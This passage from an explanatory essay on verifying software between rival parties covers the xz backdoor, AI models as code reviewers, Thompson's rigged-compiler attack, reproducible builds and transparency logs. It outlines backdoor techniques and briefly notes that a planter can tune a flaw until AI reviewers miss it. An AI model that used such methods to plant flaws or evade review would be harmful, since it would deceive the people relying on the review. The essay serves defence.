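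Three rejections are very little evidence either way, because developers who let through half of all such patches would still reject three in a row one time in eight. Wu and Lu also estimated that Linux maintainers catch only about 19% of these memory flaws when the patch involves several tasks running at once. But the committee found parts of their account misleading and concluded that the experiments didn't support the paper's main claims. The idea of completing a half-finished flaw is still sound, as the five-year example shows, but the study doesn't establish how often it would succeed.

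Critics also objected to experimenting on volunteers without their consent. The patches took up reviewers' time and could have put flaws into software that billions of devices use. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper and apologised, writing that they should have involved the kernel's community leaders beforehand. Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* that the Linux Foundation's advisory board afterwards had to check 435 earlier contributions connected with the university. The conference committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. Alice and Bob can likewise use practice code when they test their own reviewers with planted flaws, and can get everyone's agreement in advance without saying when the test will come.

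### The attacker who became a maintainer

The attack on xz, a compression library that many Linux systems include, developed more slowly. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces it back to October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful corrections. Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby and had little capacity for it. During 2022, people using the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about the slow progress and pressed him to let someone else take over. Many of the email addresses used to pressure him appear nowhere else on the internet and were probably fake. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a release in March 2023.

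In February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor's machine code to the project, disguised as compressed test files. These didn't look out of place, because the documentation had said for years that many of the test files were handmade and had no source code. A modified build script then extracted the hidden code and put it into the finished library. The script was in the release package but not in the public code repository, so anyone who reviewed only the repository couldn't have seen it. On affected systems, the attacker could run any command without logging in.

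Andres Freund, a developer who says he is not a security researcher, eventually noticed the backdoor's side effects. Remote logins on his test system were using too much processor time, with failed logins taking 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Freund (2024) described in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* how he traced these symptoms to the library. He published his warning five weeks after the first release with the backdoor, when it had mostly reached only pre-release versions of Linux. The backdoor stayed inactive under several common debugging conditions, and he might have missed a faster one.

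Sealed findings and random assignment wouldn't have helped xz much, because by 2024 it had hardly any reviewers to assign. Alice and Bob have enough reviewers, but those reviewers could still skip files that nobody can read. Alice and Bob should count any such file as unreviewed until its author supplies a readable program that generates it. This rule would have made the xz backdoor harder to hide. In March 2024 Jia Tan replaced the two files that held it, and said that the originals had been generated from random data, while the new ones used a fixed starting value so that others could reproduce them. Anyone with the generating program could have run it and compared its output with the new files.

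### Keeping a record of who approved what

Many projects use *two-person approval*, which requires someone other than the author to approve a change before it goes in. This stops a single dishonest maintainer, provided the second person is real and independent. In xz, the name Hans Jansen appeared on patches that later gave the backdoor a way into the login program. Collin reworked the last of them and Jia Tan merged it. Jansen's only other online activity was returning in 2024 to promote the version with the backdoor. An attacker who controls both the author's and the approver's accounts can approve their own changes. Alice and Bob should therefore accept approvals only from people whose identity and employer they have checked.

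A dishonest author can also exploit gaps in the approval rule. *Towards verifiable web-based code review systems* (Afzali, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2022) describes how approvals work on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Authors can't approve their own changes, but a project's owner can bypass this rule. Unless the owner turns on an extra setting, an approval also stays valid when the author changes the code afterwards, so a dishonest author can get a harmless version approved and then add the flaw. Alice and Bob can prevent this by having each approval include the hash of the exact code that the reviewer read.

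The server that stores the reviews is another weak point. Afzali and colleagues point out that a dishonest server can hide a negative review or ignore the required number of approvals, and that users have no way to find out. With their tool, SecureReview, the reviewer signs her review in the browser with a private key, which takes less than half a second. The tool stores the signed review alongside the code, so that anyone can later check whether the project followed its own rules. A signature proves that a review is genuine, but not that all the reviews are there. Since everyone knows which reviewers drew each part by lot, the parties can detect missing reviews by demanding a signed report from each reviewer, including those who found nothing.

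Organisations can also share their review records, since most programs contain a lot of code that other people wrote. Mozilla's cargo-vet, a tool for the programming language Rust, lists the outside packages that a project's reviewers have checked, along with the version, the reviewer and the standard that each package met. A reviewer can record that she checked only the changes since an earlier version, which saves rereading the rest. A project can also import the lists of organisations it trusts, and the tool reports an error if any package has neither a suitable review nor an explicit exemption.

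Alice and Bob could share the work on the detector's operating system in this way, but they shouldn't assume that each entry is a separate review. If five organisations all import one review by Bob's laboratory, the package has still had only one reviewer. Each entry needs to name the person who read the code.

### AI systems as reviewers

An AI system can search an entire program, so it doesn't need the program to be split up the way human reviewers do. Alice and Bob can each run a model of their own choice on the committed code, without relying on the other's. How much this helps depends on how many flaws the models find and how many false alarms they raise.

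*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into programs such as Firefox. Each model could read the change and search the rest of the program, but received no hint about the flaw. It got credit only if it explained the actual cause. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. The top four were statistically tied, at about three in four each.

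Combining the models helps less than those figures suggest, because they miss many of the same flaws. All eight together overlooked 23 flaws, whereas the top four alone would have overlooked about one if their misses had been independent. In 68% of the misses, the model had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but had given the wrong explanation. A human could still use such a report as a reason to look more closely at the file, but it wouldn't count as a checkable objection.

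These flaws were accidental, but an author who plants a flaw can first test it on the same models and revise it until none of them notices, so the models may well detect planted flaws less often. Yang and colleagues mention another set of tests, MalPR-Bench, which includes both malicious and harmless changes. There too, AI reviewers often blocked a malicious change without identifying what was wrong with it.

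A model that objects to nearly everything can easily block a change. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that when several mostly older models reviewed code whose known flaw a programmer had already fixed, all but one still raised an alarm on at least 88% of the samples. The remaining model did so on 68.4%. Some of these alarms pointed to other real bugs, so the true false-alarm rates are lower. But when the researchers examined 240 samples by hand, they found that 75% were false alarms.

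The clearest figures for planted backdoors come from Lily, a tool that doesn't use a language model. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes how Lily uses *fuzzing*, or running software on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. For each input, Lily records what kinds of request the software makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input causes the new version of the software to make a combination of requests that it doesn't make in ordinary tests and that the old version doesn't make for the same input. One backdoor in the researchers' collection gave an attacker full control of a file server if he typed ":)" as his username.

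In ten-minute runs, Lily caught 90% of backdoored commits on average and raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe ones. For complete releases, which bundle many changes, it caught 83% and raised false alarms on 4.3%. The commit tests included only 13 backdoors, so the 90% is a rough figure.

A low false-alarm rate matters because backdoors are rare. If ten of 10,000 changes had backdoors, Lily's rates would give the parties about nine real alarms and 20 false ones, few enough to investigate them all. A reviewer that objected to 88% of sound code would give them nearly 8,800 false alarms. Lily also supplies the input that set off each alarm, so Alice and Bob can run it themselves.

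Lily wouldn't have caught Åkesson's flaw, because his program makes no unusual requests to the operating system when it accepts a fake. It just gives the wrong answer. To find a flaw like that, Alice and Bob could have someone else write the same published formula independently, run both programs on thousands of spectra and compare the similarity scores as well as the yes-or-no answers. Åkesson's program misreads every spectrum, including those of real warheads, so its scores would be wrong from the start.

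## Matching the program to the reviewed source

Suppose the reviewers have read all of the detector's source code and found no flaw. Bob's engineers then compile it and install the result. Alice can hash the installed file, but she needs something to compare the hash with. Her own engineers could compile the approved source and see whether they get the same file.

Comparing two separately compiled copies of a program often fails even when everyone is honest, because the same source can compile to different files. The copies can also match and still contain a backdoor, because a rigged compiler will add the same one to both. Both sides must also compile exactly the files that the reviewers read. The xz attacker's build script was in the release package but not in the public repository, so anyone who reviewed only the repository would have missed it.

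### Thompson's compiler

The rigged compiler is the harder problem. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described how to hide a backdoor in a program even when the source code of both the program and its compiler is clean.

The attack works because C compilers are often written in C, so engineers use the current compiler to build the next one. A compiler can therefore contain information that has disappeared from its source. Thompson's harmless example is \v, which C programmers write for the vertical tab character. The compiler has to turn \v into the number 11. Someone first writes the 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. After that, the source can define \v as \v, because the installed compiler supplies the 11. Every later version inherits the number, although it is no longer in the source.

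Thompson did the same thing with a backdoor:

1. He added code to the compiler that looked for the source of the Unix login program. When it found this, the compiler produced a login program that accepted a password known to Thompson as well as the user's own.
2. He added more code that looked for the source of the compiler itself and inserted both additions into the output. This code has to reproduce itself, which a program can do by carrying a copy of its own text as data.
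3. He compiled the altered source once, with an honest compiler, and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both additions from the source.

If Bob has done this with match() as the target, Alice can read the source of his compiler and find nothing wrong. To be safe, she recompiles it, but the only compiler she has is Bob's. It recognizes its own source, inserts both additions and produces an exact copy of itself. She can repeat this as often as she likes without removing the backdoor. When she then compiles the detector, she gets the same rigged file as Bob, so the hashes match and she wrongly trusts the file.

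Thompson tried his compiler on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that nobody detected the attack. Thompson had also rigged the disassembler, a tool that displays a compiled program's instructions, to hide the additions. But according to *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes on the lecture, somebody noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, and the group rebuilt it from lower-level code, which accidentally removed the backdoor. If that is right, a small bug exposed Thompson's attack, and a more careful attacker would have avoided it.

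### Getting the same file twice

Alice and Bob first have to get rid of the innocent differences. A *reproducible build* is a compilation that gives exactly the same file whenever someone repeats it from the same source and tools. Most of the differences come from a few causes:

| What varies | How it changes the file | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Many tools record when they ran | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last change to the source |
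| Folder names | The compiler records where the source files were | Build in a folder with an agreed name |
| Order of files | Computers list the same files in different orders, and the build joins them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Language settings | These can affect sorting and the format of dates | Agree on one setting |
| Random numbers and leftover memory | The compiler makes random choices, or writes out bytes that it never set | Fix the random choices and set every byte |

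Even a harmless timestamp is worth removing, because a hash can't show whether two files differ by a date or by a backdoor. If the timestamp stayed, somebody would have to compare the files and decide whether they do the same thing. Wheeler points out that this is extremely difficult, whereas checking that two files are identical is easy.

The parties also need a record of the exact compiler, libraries and settings that Bob used. Other organisations, called *rebuilders*, can then each compile the approved source on their own machines and publish a signed hash of the result. The detector's installer accepts a file only if enough rebuilders have signed its hash. If two of them may be dishonest, it should require three signatures. Seven rebuilders would be enough to allow for two that are dishonest and two more that are unavailable. An attacker who breaks into Bob's build server can no longer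 change the program unnoticed, because the altered file's hash won't match the rebuilders' hashes.

Rebuilding is much more reliable than reviewing because it requires no judgement. An honest rebuilder reports the hash the computer produces. If a dishonest rebuilder reports a false hash, anybody can repeat the compilation and prove it wrong.

This already works for a very large body of software. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that the Debian version of Linux "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now stops a new package from moving towards the next release if the project's rebuilding service can't reproduce it, and stops any update that makes a reproducible package unreproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that the service had reproduced over 98% of builds for every type of processor and listed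 23,728 packages as good. Debian had been working towards reproducible packages since 2013.

The remaining 2% or less could still be several hundred packages, and an attacker needs only one. Gevers (2026) acknowledged in *Re: bits from the release team* that some packages will need exceptions, though he hopes their number will fall. Debian runs the rebuilding service, so Alice and Bob should count it as one rebuilder, however many machines it uses. The rule also controls only what Debian releases. A user who receives a different file would be protected only if their own computer checked the rebuilders' hashes before installing anything.

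A more basic weakness is that rebuilders normally all use the compiler named in the build record. If that compiler contains Thompson's backdoor, all seven honest rebuilders will sign the hash of the same rigged detector.

### Checking one compiler with another

David A. Wheeler's dissertation deals with this problem. His method, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler to check the first, and develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. In the simplest case, Alice has Bob's compiler, its source and an unrelated compiler that she trusts. She compiles the source of Bob's compiler twice, usually after a preliminary check:

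| Step | Compiler she runs | What she compiles | What she should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | Bob's compiler | Source of Bob's compiler | Bob's compiler again, whether or not it is rigged |
| First compilation | Her trusted compiler | The same source | A new compiler that follows the source but has different machine code |
| Second compilation | The new compiler | The same source | An exact copy of Bob's compiler, if his is honest |

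Finally, she compares the result of the second compilation with Bob's compiler, byte by byte.

The new compiler and Bob's have different machine code because different compilers produced them. But if Bob's matches the source, both implement the same source code, so they should give the same output for the same input. Wheeler illustrates this with a short program that prints the answer to 2 + 2. Two C compilers will almost certainly turn it into different files, but both files will print 4. In Bob's case, the program is a compiler and its output is another compiler.

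If Bob's compiler is rigged, the backdoor is in his compiled file but not in the source. Alice compiles that clean source with her trusted compiler, so the new compiler has no backdoor and can't pass one on. When she then uses the new compiler to compile the same source again, the result differs from Bob's file.

If Bob built his compiler with an older version that had different source, Alice compiles the older source first and uses the result to compile the newer source. The reviewers then have to read both versions.

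A match proves that Bob's compiler corresponds to its source only under certain assumptions. The trusted compiler, the computer it runs on and the program that compares the files must contain no backdoor that affects this test. They can be slow, or even malicious in other ways. The trusted compiler must also handle every feature of C that the source uses, including non-standard ones, as the source requires. Bob's compiler must give the same output every time for the same input, so reproducible builds are a prerequisite for the test.

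Wheeler tested four compilers:

| Compiler tested | Trusted compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc, a small C compiler | GCC | Identical after two corrections |
| A small, honest Lisp compiler | clisp | Identical |
| The same Lisp compiler with a backdoor | clisp | Different |
| GCC, a large C compiler in wide use | Intel's icc | Identical after a change to the build process |

When the test exposed the rigged compiler for Lisp, another programming language, Wheeler compared the two files and found code that looked for a login program, which a normal compiler does not need to do.

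The tests of tcc and GCC at first gave mismatches too, although neither compiler was under attack. A bug in tcc made some instructions longer than necessary, and tcc also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two. GCC's build process was supposed to recompile everything at each stage, but it copied one library from the stage before. Wheeler took a very long time to trace that mismatch through a program as large as GCC. So a mismatch gives Alice a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that Bob has cheated.

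The GCC test shows that the method works on a large compiler, but Wheeler built that copy of GCC specially for the experiment. He and a colleague had first tried to check the copy supplied with Fedora, another version of Linux. They failed because Fedora hadn't kept enough information about how that copy was built.

The method suits two rivals because they don't have to agree on a trusted compiler. Alice and Bob can each pick their own after Bob has committed to his compiled file. To escape detection, an attacker would have to put a backdoor with exactly the same effect into every compiler that either might pick. Alice can also write a simple compiler in secret, since it needs to compile only one program. Ordinary shared mistakes, which weakened voting in Knight and Leveson's experiment, matter less here because two compilers are very unlikely to contain the same hidden addition by accident.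 But if Alice finds a mismatch, she has to hand over her compiler so that others can repeat the test, because otherwise Bob can say that her compiler is at fault.

The parties should also repeat the test for every new version of the compiler. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker puts the backdoor into the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. If engineers use version 2 to compile version 3, the backdoor survives in the compiled file. Reviewers who read only the source of versions 1 and 3 would not find it.

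### Growing a compiler from a few hundred bytes

Alice may not trust any existing compiler, since almost all descend from older compiled files that nobody has read. *Bootstrappable builds* avoid this problem by starting from a *seed*, a compiled program so small that people can check every byte. Engineers use the seed to build a slightly more capable tool from readable source, use that tool to build the next, and continue until they have a modern compiler.

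Since 2022, engineers have been able to build Guix, another version of Linux, from a seed of 357 bytes. Each byte is two characters in hexadecimal, or base-16 notation, so the whole seed fits on half a printed page. It only reads pairs of these characters from a text file and writes the bytes they stand for.

With the seed, engineers can turn a list of bytes, each explained by a comment, into a working program. The first programs they build this way let them label places in the code instead of calculating every position by hand. They then build an assembler, which accepts short names for the processor's instructions, and after that a compiler for a small part of C. Several steps later they reach tcc, which can compile GCC versions up to 4.7. GCC 4.7 can compile newer versions.

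The seed is quick to read, but the reviewers also have to read the source of every tool built from it, including old compilers that have no other use today. For some tools, nobody has found a complete route from the seed. Gradle, a tool for building Java programs, depends on Kotlin, a programming language whose compiler needs both Gradle and an earlier copy of itself. Alice and Bob can avoid such loops by writing the detector in plain C and using few outside tools.

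The two countries can each follow the whole route on different makes of computer and compare hashes after every step. If the hashes differ, they know which step to examine. If the compiler they end up with is old or slow, they can use it as the trusted compiler in Wheeler's test to check a better one, then compile the detector with the better one.

### The centre that inspected Huawei's code

Britain spent years trying to match source code to the products of a supplier it didn't fully trust. The Chinese company Huawei made equipment for British telephone and internet networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. Huawei owned the centre and supplied the source code. The centre's staff of about 40 needed the same British security clearance as intelligence officers.

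From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The other members came from the government and the telecoms industry. The NCSC had the final say over which products the centre examined, and the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters.

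In 2018 alone, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the British network operators. But the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) said that nobody could be confident that the source code the centre examined was the code running in British networks. The centre had then been open for more than eight years.

Huawei had submitted four products for a test of whether the centre could build an equivalent program from the source. It had produced a repeatable build of one, a broadband product, but no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. The centre hadn't finished checking the other three.

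The centre traced the trouble to how Huawei built its software. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the compilers could give different output each time. Components with the same version number had different contents. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei had rejected its findings. The NCSC didn't believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. But this disorder would help someone who wanted to cheat, because a deliberate change would be hard to pick out among so many accidental ones.

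Huawei later made some progress. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), eight product builds met the NCSC's standard in 2020, and Huawei promised that from December 2020 every official release of its network products sold in Britain would meet it too. The standard was looser than a reproducible build, because it required only that the centre be able to link the source to the product easily and explain any differences. Alice and Bob should insist on identical files, because otherwise they will argue about whether an explanation is good enough.

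Even a perfect match wouldn't have made the equipment safe. The Oversight Board warned in 2019 that linking source to program gives no assurance about the software's quality or security. In 2020, although more builds were passing the test, the NCSC saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

The centre also depended on Huawei for hardware and for its managing director's authority over money and staff. Ernst & Young noted that the hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests in 2020, and that the letter granting the director's authority expired that December before Huawei renewed it. The Oversight Board was satisfied that the late deliveries hadn't affected the centre's work, but a supplier with something to hide could cause such delays on purpose. Alice should therefore refuse to start the review until a rebuild succeeds, so that Bob is the one who loses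 time if his build process is a mess.

### What a perfect match leaves open

If the rebuilders all get the same file, Wheeler's method finds no problem with the compiler, and the detector's installed file has the right hash, Alice has good evidence that the file matches the approved source. But that source may still contain a flaw. Åkesson's contest entry would pass all these tests, because his trick is in the source and a compiler that hasn't been tampered with reproduces it.

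A rigged device can still show inspectors the approved file while running a different one. Wheeler suggests that inspectors make this harder by switching the device off and reading its storage directly.

The hardware below the operating system also contains software. Many processors have *microcode*, built-in instructions that control how the processor carries out ordinary ones. Thompson warned that a well-hidden flaw there would be "almost impossible to detect". Alice and Bob can review and rebuild microcode as they would other software, but only if the manufacturer gives them the source.

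Inspectors can't match circuits to their design the way they match a program to its source, because a physical object has no equivalent of a hash. Wheeler explains that someone could in principle check a chip against its design in much the same way as a compiler against its source. But inspectors would need something like an electron microscope, and they would get false alarms because real chips have small, harmless defects. They may not even have the right design, since manufacturers often alter the layout during production and some contracts forbid the chip's own designers from seeing the final version.

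Inspectors who did all this successfully would have checked only one chip. They would have to examine a second chip from the beginning, even if the factory made both at the same time, whereas with software they can confirm in seconds that a second copy is identical to the first.

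## Making sure everyone receives the same version

Inspectors can easily check the detector's hash while there is only one approved version. But if the treaty grows to cover hundreds of detectors and Bob's laboratory issues corrections every few months, inspectors may start accepting any update that carries the laboratory's signature. Bob can then sign two versions of the next update. He sends the clean one to the reviewers and almost every site, and the rigged one to the single base where he plans to present a fake warhead. Both signatures are genuine, and when the reviewers compile the approved source, they get the clean file and find nothing wrong.

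Something similar happened to websites in 2011. A browser confirms that it has reached the real google.com by checking a certificate, a signed statement from one of the many companies that browsers trust. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* describes how someone used a false certificate from one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. DigiNotar had known for more than a month that intruders had breached its systems. It had issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, and the full number may never be known because it had no record of some of them.

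### A list that every device checks

A *transparency log* is a public record that people can add to but can't alter without being noticed. For the detector, each entry would contain a version number and the hash of the program. Every detector would install a file only if its hash is in the log.

If Bob leaves the rigged version out of the log, the detector at the base rejects it. If he logs it, Alice's *monitor*, someone who reads every new entry, finds a hash that the reviewers never approved. The monitor needs only the hashes, so Bob doesn't have to publish the program.

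The log doesn't stop Bob from adding the rigged version, and he might use it before anyone reads the entry. Alice can insist that detectors also refuse any version that has been in the log for less than, say, two weeks, so that her monitor has time to object.

### A hash tree of four entries

Logs use a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, so that a detector can check one entry without the whole log. The tree combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left.

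SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version with two-digit hashes. It combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the four entries have the hashes 12, 47, 85 and 31.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365 | 65 |
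| Combine entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 85 + 7 × 31 = 472 | 72 |
| Combine the two results | 3 × 65 + 7 × 72 = 699 | 99 |

The last number, 99, is the *root*. The log's operator signs it together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a *checkpoint*.

Suppose an inspector has a file whose hash is 85, and the operator claims that it is entry 3. To prove it, the operator gives her an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the hashes 31 and 65. She combines 85 with 31 to get 72, then 65 with 72 to get 99, which matches the root. If she had a rigged file with hash 58, the same steps would give 91 and then 32, and she would reject it. With two-digit numbers, anyone could easily find false values that produce 99, but nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256.

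Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the total is about 640 bytes.

The operator can also prove that the log has only grown. Say Bob adds two entries with the hashes 23 and 64, which combine to give 17. The new root is 16, the last two digits of 3 × 99 + 7 × 17 = 416. Anyone who remembers the old root, 99, needs only the 17 to check that it leads to the new one. If Bob had meanwhile replaced entry 3 with his rigged file, the first four entries would give 32 instead of 99, and the new root would be 15. With a real hash function, he couldn't then connect the old root to the new one.

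This *consistency proof* takes a single hash because the four old entries form a complete half of the new tree. Other cases take a few more. *RFC 9162*, a specification for certificate logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example in which a log grows from three entries to seven and the proof takes four hashes. By its formula, the proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

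An inclusion proof doesn't show that a version is the latest. Bob could offer the base an old version that the reviewers approved before they found a flaw in it. The inspectors should therefore bring a current list of withdrawn versions.

### When the log has two histories

If Bob runs the log, he can cheat by keeping two copies of it. In one, entry 3 is the clean program and the root is 99, while in the other, entry 3 is the rigged program and the root is 32. He gives the base the rigged copy and everyone else the clean one. Every proof works, and each copy can keep growing consistently for years. This is called a *split view*. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their specification doesn't prevent it and that users therefore have to trust each log.

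People could discover the trick by comparing roots, but inspectors inside a weapons base may have no way to contact anyone. *Witnesses* can make the comparison for them in advance. A witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new checkpoint with a consistency proof, and the witness signs the checkpoint only if the proof is correct. An honest witness that has signed the root 99 for four entries will never sign 32.

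The detector then refuses any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda shows how to pack the inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the signatures into one small file that a device can check offline. So the inspectors can carry everything they need into the base.

Witnesses need few resources because they store only one checkpoint per log and don't read the entries. This also means they can't tell a rigged program from a clean one, and Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses that this remains the monitors' job. A dishonest operator can also try to hide a rigged entry from monitors by giving them an old checkpoint from before it was added. Valsorda's original design allowed this, and he recommends that monitors check the dates on the witnesses' signatures.

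### How many witnesses must be honest

Suppose a detector requires k signatures from n witnesses, f of whom are dishonest. To split the view, Bob needs k signatures on each history. Any two groups of k witnesses must have at least 2k − n members in common, and those members have to be dishonest, because an honest witness won't sign both histories. The split is therefore impossible if

f < 2k − n

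Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign, so updates can continue only if k is at most n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 3f + 1, which means more than two-thirds of the witnesses must be honest. Niels Möller reached the same result on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that develops transparency logs.

| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|
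| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |

A vote among reviewers needed only 2f + 1 members because all the honest reviewers reviewed the same code. But Bob can send one history to half of the honest witnesses and the other history to the rest.

A simple majority of witnesses is therefore not enough. In another message to the list, Niels Möller considered a rule requiring eight signatures out of 15. A dishonest operator can show each history to seven honest witnesses, and one dishonest witness who signs both brings each total to eight. He still thought the rule was a reasonable start, because the 15 witnesses were identical devices, and someone who corrupted their software updates could take over all of them as easily as one. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold the 15 devices but that a single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for them, so Alice should count them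 as one witness.

Valsorda's own demonstration has a similar weakness. It requires signatures from two of three witnesses, and his company, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the witnesses. Geomys could sign two histories with its own witness and get a different outside witness to sign each. According to Transparency.dev, one of the outside witnesses is a test service that nobody should rely on. This matters little for a demonstration, but a treaty would need to require all three signatures or add more witnesses.

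Devices can require fewer signatures if monitors require more. In Valsorda's example, devices require signatures from three of ten witnesses. Monitors must then see signatures from at least eight, because any group of eight overlaps with any group of three. Eight signatures are enough only if every witness is honest. With two dishonest witnesses, monitors would need all ten.

If only Alice and Bob are involved, they can each run one witness and require both signatures. Bob then can't show different versions to different parties unless Alice's witness signs the conflicting versions, which would help him deceive her own inspectors. Either country can block an update by refusing to sign, but the detectors will keep running their current version.

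### Three logs in use

The best-known logs for software differ in how much of this they do.

| | Go's checksum database | Sigstore's log, Rekor | Private Cloud Compute's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Packages and build tools for the programming language Go | Open-source software signed through Sigstore | Software on the servers that handle Apple's AI requests |
| Who writes to it | Google | Anyone who signs through Sigstore | Apple |
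| Who monitors it | Independent services | Package maintainers who choose to | Outside researchers |
| Who witnesses it | OmniWitness, an early witness network, has covered it | OmniWitness has covered it | Not among the logs that Transparency.dev names |
| What a user's device refuses | A new public package whose hash doesn't match the log | Depends on the installer, and some check nothing | To send data to a server that can't prove it runs listed software |

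Go's database is the closest to what Alice and Bob need. Google records the hash of every package version that passes through its download server. When a programmer adds a public package for the first time, the go command, which downloads the package, looks up its hash in the database. Go's *Proposal* explains that this replaces the earlier practice of trusting whichever copy arrived first.

*I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes Source Spotter, a monitor that a developer outside Google has run since 2020. It checks that Go's checksum database never gives two hashes for the same version. It also recompiles Go's build tools from source and compares the results with the hashes in the database. By October 2025 it had matched all 2,672 files released since Go 1.21.0. To guard against Thompson's attack, the developer began with two different C compilers on two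 versions of Linux and got identical files every time.

The monitoring found two mistakes by Google, which had built one release for ARM processors with the wrong setting and logged another version it never meant to release. Both were harmless, though the accidental entry has to stay in the log forever. The same developer has also found problems with many certificate logs since 2017.

A monitor can also receive a special version. Google could give Source Spotter source code with a backdoor and give everyone else clean source code. A program with the same backdoor would then match Source Spotter's copy of the source, and the monitor would report no problem. Source Spotter publishes the hash of all the source code it compiles so that others can compare it with the hash of their own copies.

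Even a well-monitored log can't protect devices that check its proofs incorrectly. OSV's *GO-2026-6179* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that a malicious download server could forge some of the hashes used in a proof and deliver any package. Monitors couldn't have noticed, because the package never appeared in the log. The mistake, which Valsorda is credited with reporting, affected every earlier version of the go command. OSV's *GO-2026-6180* (2026) describes a related flaw that the download server and the database could exploit together. Google runs both by default, so the log had failed to protect users from its own operator. Alice and Bob should each write their own program for checking proofs and run both on every update.

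Sigstore is a free service for signing open-source software. Its log, Rekor, records which project and which automated build produced each signature. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and signs a malicious release, Rekor will record that too, and the maintainer may be the only person who knows the entry is false. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that a log protects much less when nobody watches for new entries. In December 2025 the company was still preparing Sigstore's monitoring tool for regular use, and maintainers had to run it themselves. An alert service like the one that already exists for Go was only a possible next step.

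Installers also have to check the signatures. At the end of 2024, Educated Guesswork could find no automatic signature check when people installed from PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. Many popular packages there were also unsigned.

In *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore promised to strengthen the log by building witnessing into version 2. But it has since decided to keep version 1 as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future, because version 2 would break some existing programs. Projects can still opt in to version 2.

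A user can also require entries in several logs, so that one dishonest operator can't deceive the user alone. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in one of Sigstore's software libraries before version 1.2.0. The library didn't check that the entries came from different logs, so a single compromised log could satisfy a rule that required two or more.

Apple's log has the strictest rule for devices. It covers Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that a device will send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. The proof is an attestation, a record of the code the server has loaded, signed by the server's hardware. If the hardware is sound, Apple can't send one person's requests to a server with altered software unless it lists that software publicly.

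Outside researchers have to work out whether the listed software is safe. Apple gives them tools and pays for the flaws they find, but they may have to wait for the software. In a statement reposted on ComputerBase, Apple said it would publish each version within 90 days of adding it to the log. Until then, outsiders may have only a hash, from which they can learn that a new version exists but not what it does. Alice should insist that reviewers approve the program before its hash enters the log.

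In June 2026, Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reported that Apple was also starting to use Google's data centres. Apple keeps a second log there of every machine in the system, so that nobody can secretly add a rigged one. For components that someone could use to steal data, it requires proofs based on hardware from at least two independent suppliers. But Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple both writes the log and makes the devices that check it, so Alice could not accept the same arrangement from Bob.

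Private Cloud Compute has also had an ordinary software flaw. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Sentry, 2026) reports that Apple paid a Sentry researcher $150,000 for finding it. A log can't prevent such flaws, because every server may receive the same faulty program and the log will still list it correctly.

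## Letting one side prepare and the other choose

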